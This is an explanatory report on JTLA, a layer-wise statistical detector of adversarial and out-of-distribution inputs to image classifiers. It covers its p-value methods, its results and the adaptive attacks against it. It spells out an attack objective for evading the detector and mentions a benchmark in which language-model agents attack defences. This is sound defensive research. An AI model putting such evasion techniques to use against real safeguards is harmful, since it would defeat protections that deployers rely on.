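$$q_{\text{LPE}}(\mathbf t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\,[\,G(\mathbf t)\le G(\mathbf t_n)\,]$$

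which is the share of the $N$ normal points that are at least as isolated. This can reveal a strange combination of values even if each is ordinary by itself. The drawback is that it needs many samples to be accurate, and the experiments had only 500 to 5,000 per class. Raghuram and colleagues think this is why Fisher's method usually did at least as well, which surprised them given its assumption of independence.

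### Separate scores for attacks and OOD inputs

For adversarial inputs, JTLA compares the predicted class $\hat c$ with the best-fitting alternative:

$$S_{\text{adv}}=\log\frac{\max_{c\neq\hat c}\,q_c}{q_{\hat c}}$$

where each $q$ is an aggregate p-value. Suppose that, over all layers, the invented input has an aggregate p-value of 0.001 for the predicted class and 0.3 for class 2. Its score is $\log(0.3/0.001)$, or about 5.7. A normal, correctly classified input might instead have 0.5 for its predicted class and 0.001 for the best alternative, for a score of about $-6.2$. A normal input that the network simply gets wrong may fit both classes reasonably well, which puts it somewhere in between.

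Since no available label is right for an OOD input, JTLA then uses only the predicted class:

$$S_{\text{OOD}}=-\log q_{\hat c}$$

With the same value of 0.001, this score is about 6.9. An operator who expects both kinds of anomaly could run both tests, but two tests that each falsely flag 1% of normal inputs could together flag up to 2%.

### False alarms when the layers are not independent

Fisher's method assumes independent tests, but each layer of a network is computed from the one before. If the tests at all eight layers always gave the same p-value, a detector using Fisher's standard threshold, meant to give 5% false alarms, would flag about 19% of normal inputs.

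JTLA avoids this problem by setting its threshold on normal data. The operator scores normal inputs with the entire procedure and picks the lowest threshold that flags no more than the tolerated share of them. (The paper's formula gives the highest such threshold, which would flag nothing, but clearly the lowest is intended.) The scores already reflect any dependence between the layers and the pair values that are not true p-values, so the threshold accounts for both.

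The threshold still controls the false-alarm rate only approximately. With 8,000 normal inputs and a tolerance of 1%, it depends on the 80 highest scores. The formula also reuses the data that supplied the neighbours and p-values, so new normal inputs may look slightly more unusual and cause more false alarms than planned. Using a separate set of normal inputs to set the threshold would avoid this. Even with a correct threshold, the detector may miss many anomalies, because Fisher's method may still give too much weight to layers that repeat the same information.

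### Later detectors based on multiple testing

Later researchers developed the statistical side of this approach, mainly for OOD inputs. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, do not cite JTLA, but they also test several statistics and combine the p-values. They mix different kinds of statistic, using Mahalanobis and Gram scores from several layers and an energy score calculated from the network's output. They also replace Fisher's method with a rule that allows any dependence between the tests. After sorting the $K$ p-values from smallest to largest, the detector flags the input if, for any $i$,

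$$\hat q_{(i)}\le\frac{\alpha\, i}{K\,(1+\epsilon)\sum_{j=1}^{K}1/j}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the tolerated false alarm rate and $\epsilon$ is a safety margin for estimating p-values from limited data. The drawback is that the test is strict. With eleven scores, $\alpha=0.1$ and a cautious $\epsilon=1$, a single p-value triggers an alarm only if it is below about 0.0015.

Magesh and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the false alarm rate stays within a set limit for the calibration set (normal samples used to estimate p-values) that an operator actually has, provided the set is large enough. This is stronger than earlier guarantees, which typically limited the rate on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. In their experiments, they took the calibration images from the training data, which strictly speaking weakens the guarantee if the network had already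 learned from those images. The measured false alarm rates still stayed within the limit.

Combining different statistics also made detection more consistent. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and a false alarm rate of 10%, the energy score on a DenseNet detected 42.40% to 96.89% of OOD images, depending on which of four collections they came from. The combined detector detected 94.57% to 97.78%.

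Li, Li and colleagues (2024) compared five ways of combining p-values across layers in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion*. They point out that flagging an input whenever it looks unusual at any layer makes false alarms accumulate. With eight independent layers and a 5% false-alarm rate at each, the overall rate would be about 34%. On CIFAR-10, using a nearest-neighbour score, the detector missed 7.47% of out-of-distribution images when it combined layers with Fisher's method, compared with 24.09% when it used only the last layer.

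That reduction may overstate the improvement. The paper's rule uses Fisher's textbook threshold, which would probably reject more than the intended 5% of normal images because the layers are related. The probability that the detector ranks a random OOD image as more unusual than a random normal one does not depend on a threshold, and it rose only from 95.78% to 96.87%. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 83.37% to 93.27%, which is better evidence that the earlier layers help.

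Brown's correction adjusts Fisher's threshold for dependence by changing the chi-squared distribution to match the mean and variance of Fisher's sum on normal data. This makes the threshold easier to interpret but leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged, so it cannot improve detection by itself. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) applies the correction to a combination of 14 existing OOD scores. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (2024) also combines different scores, many of which do not need access to the inner layers.

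A different kind of dependence arises when an operator tests many inputs against the same normal data. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows that this dependence can invalidate Fisher's method for combining results from several inputs, but JTLA combines results only within a single input.

*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) applies the same statistical approach to language models. It estimates p-values from prompts that did not lead to false answers, then combines several scores to decide whether a new answer is likely to be a hallucination.

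## How well did JTLA work, and did it survive adaptive attacks?

JTLA detected standard attacks better than most competing methods. Its results were less consistent against an adaptive attack that its own developers designed, and that attack was too weak to show how well JTLA would work against a determined attacker.

### How the team tested it

Raghuram and colleagues trained an ordinary network on each of three ten-class sets of small images: CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. Accuracy on clean images was 95.45% for CIFAR-10, 99.12% for MNIST and 89.42% for SVHN.

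They compared JTLA with Mahalanobis, LID, Odds, Deep kNN and the Trust score, but not with the Gram detector. They used five-fold cross-validation on each test set, fitting the detectors on four parts and measuring performance on the fifth, and holding out each part once. They also trained Mahalanobis and LID on adversarial examples made from the four fitting parts.

The main results use the mildest version of each attack, such as PGD with a budget of 1/255, because the team expected the smallest changes to be the hardest to detect. The listed PGD step size of 0.05 looks odd because it is nearly 13 times that budget, so at each step most pixels could only jump to one end of their allowed range.

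The team used two measures of performance:

- **Average precision.** Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are adversarial, and recall is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags. Average precision averages the first over all levels of the second. A perfect detector scores 1, while one that guesses at random scores about the share of adversarial inputs in the test.
- **Partial AUC.** A curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Partial AUC is the area under the part of the curve with few false alarms, here below 20%, scaled so that a perfect detector scores 1.

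Even a 20% false alarm rate is far higher than most operators could accept. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks with a 1% false alarm rate, about eleven of every twelve alarms would still be false.

### Results on standard attacks

| Test | Average precision, Fisher | Average precision, aK-LPE | Partial AUC, Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 0.966 | 0.965 | 0.938 |
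| CIFAR-10, PGD (1/255) | 0.771 | 0.744 | 0.779 |
| SVHN, Carlini-Wagner | 0.963 | 0.956 | 0.921 |
| SVHN, PGD (1/255) | 0.738 | 0.716 | 0.803 |

PGD was clearly harder to detect, as the drop in partial AUC shows. Average precision fell too, but it also falls when a test contains fewer adversarial inputs, whereas partial AUC does not depend on their share.

The team also removed parts of JTLA to see which ones mattered. Testing pairs of layers made almost no difference to detection. On SVHN under PGD, the Fisher version had an average precision of 0.7382 with the pairs and 0.7393 without them, and leaving them out was also very slightly better in the other three tests. On CIFAR-10, JTLA could therefore have dropped the 28 values that came from pairs, out of 36 in each comparison, without making detection meaningfully worse.

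Using many layers helped more, though not in every case. On SVHN under PGD, average precision was 0.635 with the final layer alone and 0.738 with all layers. On CIFAR-10, it rose only from 0.740 to 0.771 under PGD and did not improve under Carlini-Wagner. Raghuram and colleagues note that the Carlini-Wagner attack works directly on the final layer's scores, so it makes sense that the attack is detectable there.

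Comparing the predicted class with the best alternative also worked better than looking at the predicted class alone in all four tests, with gains of 0.004 to 0.030 using Fisher's method. This supports JTLA's premise that an attacked image still looks typical of its original class.

JTLA beat the other detectors in almost every comparison on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On MNIST, Odds did better under PGD, and both Odds and Trust matched or slightly beat JTLA under Carlini-Wagner and FGSM. But MNIST was easy for most of the detectors; under PGD, all except LID and Deep kNN had a partial AUC above 0.95.

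Another experiment tested detectors on attacks they had not trained on. Mahalanobis was among the best at detecting PGD on CIFAR-10 after training on Carlini-Wagner examples, but did poorly at detecting Carlini-Wagner after training on PGD. JTLA, which trains on no attacks, was at or near the top in most of these tests, though Odds beat it at detecting Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10. This is good evidence for training detectors only on normal data, at least when attackers don't know about the detector.

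JTLA was also fairly fast. On SVHN, the Fisher version took 6.37 minutes per fold, compared with 4.19 for Mahalanobis, 23.54 for Deep kNN, 33.60 for Odds and 100.80 for LID. On MNIST it took 0.92 minutes. Trust was the fastest on every dataset, at 0.24 to 0.60 minutes.

### Results on out-of-distribution inputs

In the OOD tests, the team gave the MNIST network images of letters from Not-MNIST and the CIFAR-10 network images of house numbers from SVHN. In a harder and more realistic test, they gave the CIFAR-10 network photographs of unfamiliar objects from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They also mixed in images of random pixels.

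JTLA beat Deep kNN and Trust in every case but did not match Mahalanobis. Mahalanobis had an advantage because Raghuram and colleagues trained it on OOD images from half of the outlier classes. They tested all the detectors on the other half, which came from the same collection. They argue that real operators rarely have such examples to train on. That is often true, but an operator who has them would have reason to choose Mahalanobis.

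### The adaptive attack

The team's adaptive attack tries to give the altered image the wrong neighbours inside the network as well as the wrong label. For an image $x$ of class $c$ and a target class $c'$, it looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$J(\delta)=\|\delta\|_2^2+\lambda\log\sum_{\ell}\sum_{n:\,c_n=c}h_\ell(x+\delta,x_n)-\lambda\log\sum_{\ell}\sum_{n:\,c_n=c'}h_\ell(x+\delta,x_n)$$

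Here $h_\ell$ measures how close the altered image is to a stored normal image $x_n$ at layer $\ell$, and is near 1 for close neighbours and near 0 for distant ones. Minimising $J$ keeps the change small while moving the image's layer representations away from its own class and towards the target class. The weight $\lambda$ balances these aims. Neighbour counts change in jumps, so the team replaced them with this smooth measure to get a usable gradient.

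The results varied by dataset:

- **CIFAR-10.** JTLA had the best average precision, but Mahalanobis had a slightly higher partial AUC than the aK-LPE version.
- **SVHN.** Odds overtook JTLA on average precision. On partial AUC, JTLA was better for small changes and Odds for larger ones.
- **MNIST.** The partial AUC of the Fisher version fell markedly as the changes grew, while the aK-LPE version beat all the other detectors.

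Detection on MNIST probably falls further than the graph shows, because each point covers all attacks up to a given size. The results for large changes therefore include the small ones, which are easily detected.

Raghuram and colleagues deserve credit for running this test and publishing a result that hurt their own method, but their attack had weaknesses. They assumed an attacker who knew everything about the network but only part of the detector, and who might not know the detector's threshold or which layers it used. The attack also targeted only the class that the network ranked second, although another class might have been easier to reach.

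A more serious problem is that the attack optimized neighbour counts rather than JTLA's detection score. Those counts are pooled over all layers, so a large gain in some layers can make up for little change in others. JTLA tests each layer separately and could still detect the input from the layers that had barely changed. The appendix describes a version that treats each layer separately, but the experiments used the pooled one.

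The team also counted an attack as successful once it changed the predicted class, even if JTLA would have flagged the result, and searched for the smallest $\lambda$ that achieved this. A small $\lambda$ puts little weight on changing the neighbours, so the search favoured small changes over ones that would evade the detector.

All the adaptive examples targeted the Fisher version. The better result for aK-LPE on MNIST therefore shows only that an attack on the Fisher version did not carry over well to aK-LPE. This experiment does not show how aK-LPE would do against an attack made for it.

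### Is detection any easier than classification?

Tramèr's *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) gives a more general reason to doubt the adaptive results. He examined 14 detectors, including JTLA, and notes that the vast majority had no adaptive evaluation. JTLA had one, but he considers the attack it used very unlikely to approximate the worst case.

On MNIST, by his reading, JTLA missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks with an $\ell_2$ length of up to 8.9, at a false-alarm rate of up to 20%. But 8.9 is much more than the average distance between an MNIST digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often replace a 4 with a genuine 9, which a detector should not flag. JTLA's high detection rate therefore suggests that the attack failed to find easy ways to evade it.

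For CIFAR-10, Tramèr used a theorem that links detectors to classifiers. Suppose a detector accepts a clean image and labels it correctly, and for every change up to size $\epsilon$ it either rejects the altered image or labels it correctly. Then one can build a classifier that never rejects anything and labels the image correctly under every change up to $\epsilon/2$.

The construction is simple. If the detector accepts an input, the classifier uses its label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches within a distance of $\epsilon/2$ for any input that the detector accepts, and uses that label instead. The search must succeed, because the original clean image is within that distance. Whatever it finds is at most $\epsilon/2+\epsilon/2=\epsilon$ from the original, where every accepted input has the right label. (Error-correcting codes work in a similar way: a code that can detect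 a certain number of errors can correct half as many.)

JTLA missed up to 19% of adaptive attacks of length up to 4 on CIFAR-10, with up to 20% false alarms, and the network itself got about 5% of clean images wrong. If these were worst-case figures, the detector would be robust on at least

$$1-(0.05+0.19+0.20)=0.56$$

or 56% of images. By the theorem, there would then be a classifier with at least 56% accuracy against every change of length up to 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of managed 10%.

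This doesn't prove that JTLA fails. The theorem's classifier would need a search that nobody can do efficiently on a deep network, so a good detector could exist without leading to a practical classifier. Tramèr argues that nobody knows how to turn this kind of extra computation into robustness, and that the obstacle seems to be a lack of training data. He concludes that JTLA "can probably be broken by stronger attacks", but he did not attack it himself.

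The 56% is also Tramèr's inference, not a claim by Raghuram and colleagues, whose detection rate included many changes much shorter than 4. The theorem does not apply to JTLA's OOD results, since an OOD input has no correct label to recover. Given the theorem, though, the adaptive results on CIFAR-10 do look too good. Twelve of the 14 detectors had the same problem, and other researchers later broke many of them.

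Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust to changes of size $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a slow detector for changes of size $\epsilon$. Systems with mathematical guarantees fit this pattern closely. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had 39% certified accuracy for changes of size 4/255, and a detector had 37% for changes of size 8/255. Letting a system reject inputs seems to roughly double the size of change it can handle, which is useful but much less than many detector papers implied.

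### Classifiers that may abstain

Raghuram and Jha later worked on classifiers that can decline to answer. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) point out that most tests don't penalize a classifier for rejecting an altered image. In a self-driving car, rejecting a readable speed-limit sign may require a person to step in, and an attacker could trigger such rejections with tiny changes. One earlier method, CCAT, scored 75.50% on MNIST by the usual measure, but for 99.30% of test images, some change of at most 0.02 per pixel made it reject the image.

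Their alternative charges for rejections according to the size of the change $r$:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\max\big(\mathbf 1[\text{wrong label}],\ \mathbf 1[\text{rejected}]\cdot\ell^{\text{rej}}(r)\big)\Big],\qquad r=\|x'-x\|$$

The rejection loss $\ell^{\text{rej}}$ is highest for a clean image and never rises as the image is perturbed more. JTLA's tests did not include a loss like this. They measured false alarms on clean images, but not how easily an attacker could make JTLA reject an image that the network still labelled correctly.

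The team's method, CPR, starts with an adversarially trained classifier. For each input, it uses PGD to search for a nearby input that the classifier labels differently, and rejects the original if it finds one. Suppose every clean image is at least $3\epsilon/4$ from the classifier's decision boundary, and CPR rejects every input within $\epsilon/4$ of it. An image changed by up to $\epsilon/2$ then keeps the right label, and one changed by more than that, up to $\epsilon$, either keeps it or is rejected. A wider rejection zone can protect images that start closer to the boundary, but smaller changes will then trigger rejections.

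Chen and colleagues tested CPR much more thoroughly than the JTLA team had tested their detector. Some attacks were designed to make CPR reject slightly altered images, and others to make it accept a confident mistake. The researchers tried every possible target class and counted CPR as beaten on an image if any attack worked.

On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and no penalty for rejecting altered images, the better version of CPR was robust on 57.1% of images, compared with 50.0% for the best alternative. Its score stayed at 57.1% when rejecting changes of up to a tenth of the budget counted as an error, while CCAT's fell from 27.7% to zero. At twice the budget, CPR scored 21.9% and the best alternative 15.1%. CPR did worse than several alternatives in one MNIST test with a heavier penalty for rejecting large changes, because it tended to reject images that the others could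 still classify.

CPR's 57.1% is close to the 56% that Tramèr derived for JTLA, but it covers much smaller changes. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, changes within CPR's 8/255 budget have an $\ell_2$ length of at most about 1.74, compared with 4 for JTLA. If JTLA were 56% robust at length 4, it would nearly match CPR on all the changes CPR faced and also handle far larger ones, which seems unlikely for a detector without any adversarial training.

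### Outside tests and newer detectors

No clear report of an outside group breaking JTLA has surfaced. The most relevant later work is *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, which presents a general adaptive attack on detectors that rely on adversarial inputs having different statistics in a network's hidden layers. It cites JTLA as a detector that combines statistics from several layers. Because the attack targets an assumption JTLA shares, it would be a more relevant test than the attack in JTLA's original evaluation, which used pooled neighbour counts.

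AutoAdvExBench covers LID and CPR but not JTLA. None of its language-model agents produced a working attack on CPR, but their failure is only weak evidence that CPR is robust. The agents also failed against all 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, largely because they kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. They did not have this problem with BAARD, a detector from 2023, and every agent cut its accuracy from 94.1% to 1.3% or less. Carlini and colleagues caution that some of their implementations may be simplified, so a successful attack in the benchmark does not prove that the original defence is broken.

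Researchers are still building detectors similar to JTLA. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) presents one that also looks for inconsistencies between layers and needs no adversarial examples for fitting. It combines two scores. On CIFAR-10, one was better at detecting FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack, while the other was better at detecting PGD and the gradient-free Square Attack. The paper's comparison under standard attacks includes LID and Deep kNN, both from 2018, but not JTLA, so it doesn't show whether the newer method improves on JTLA.
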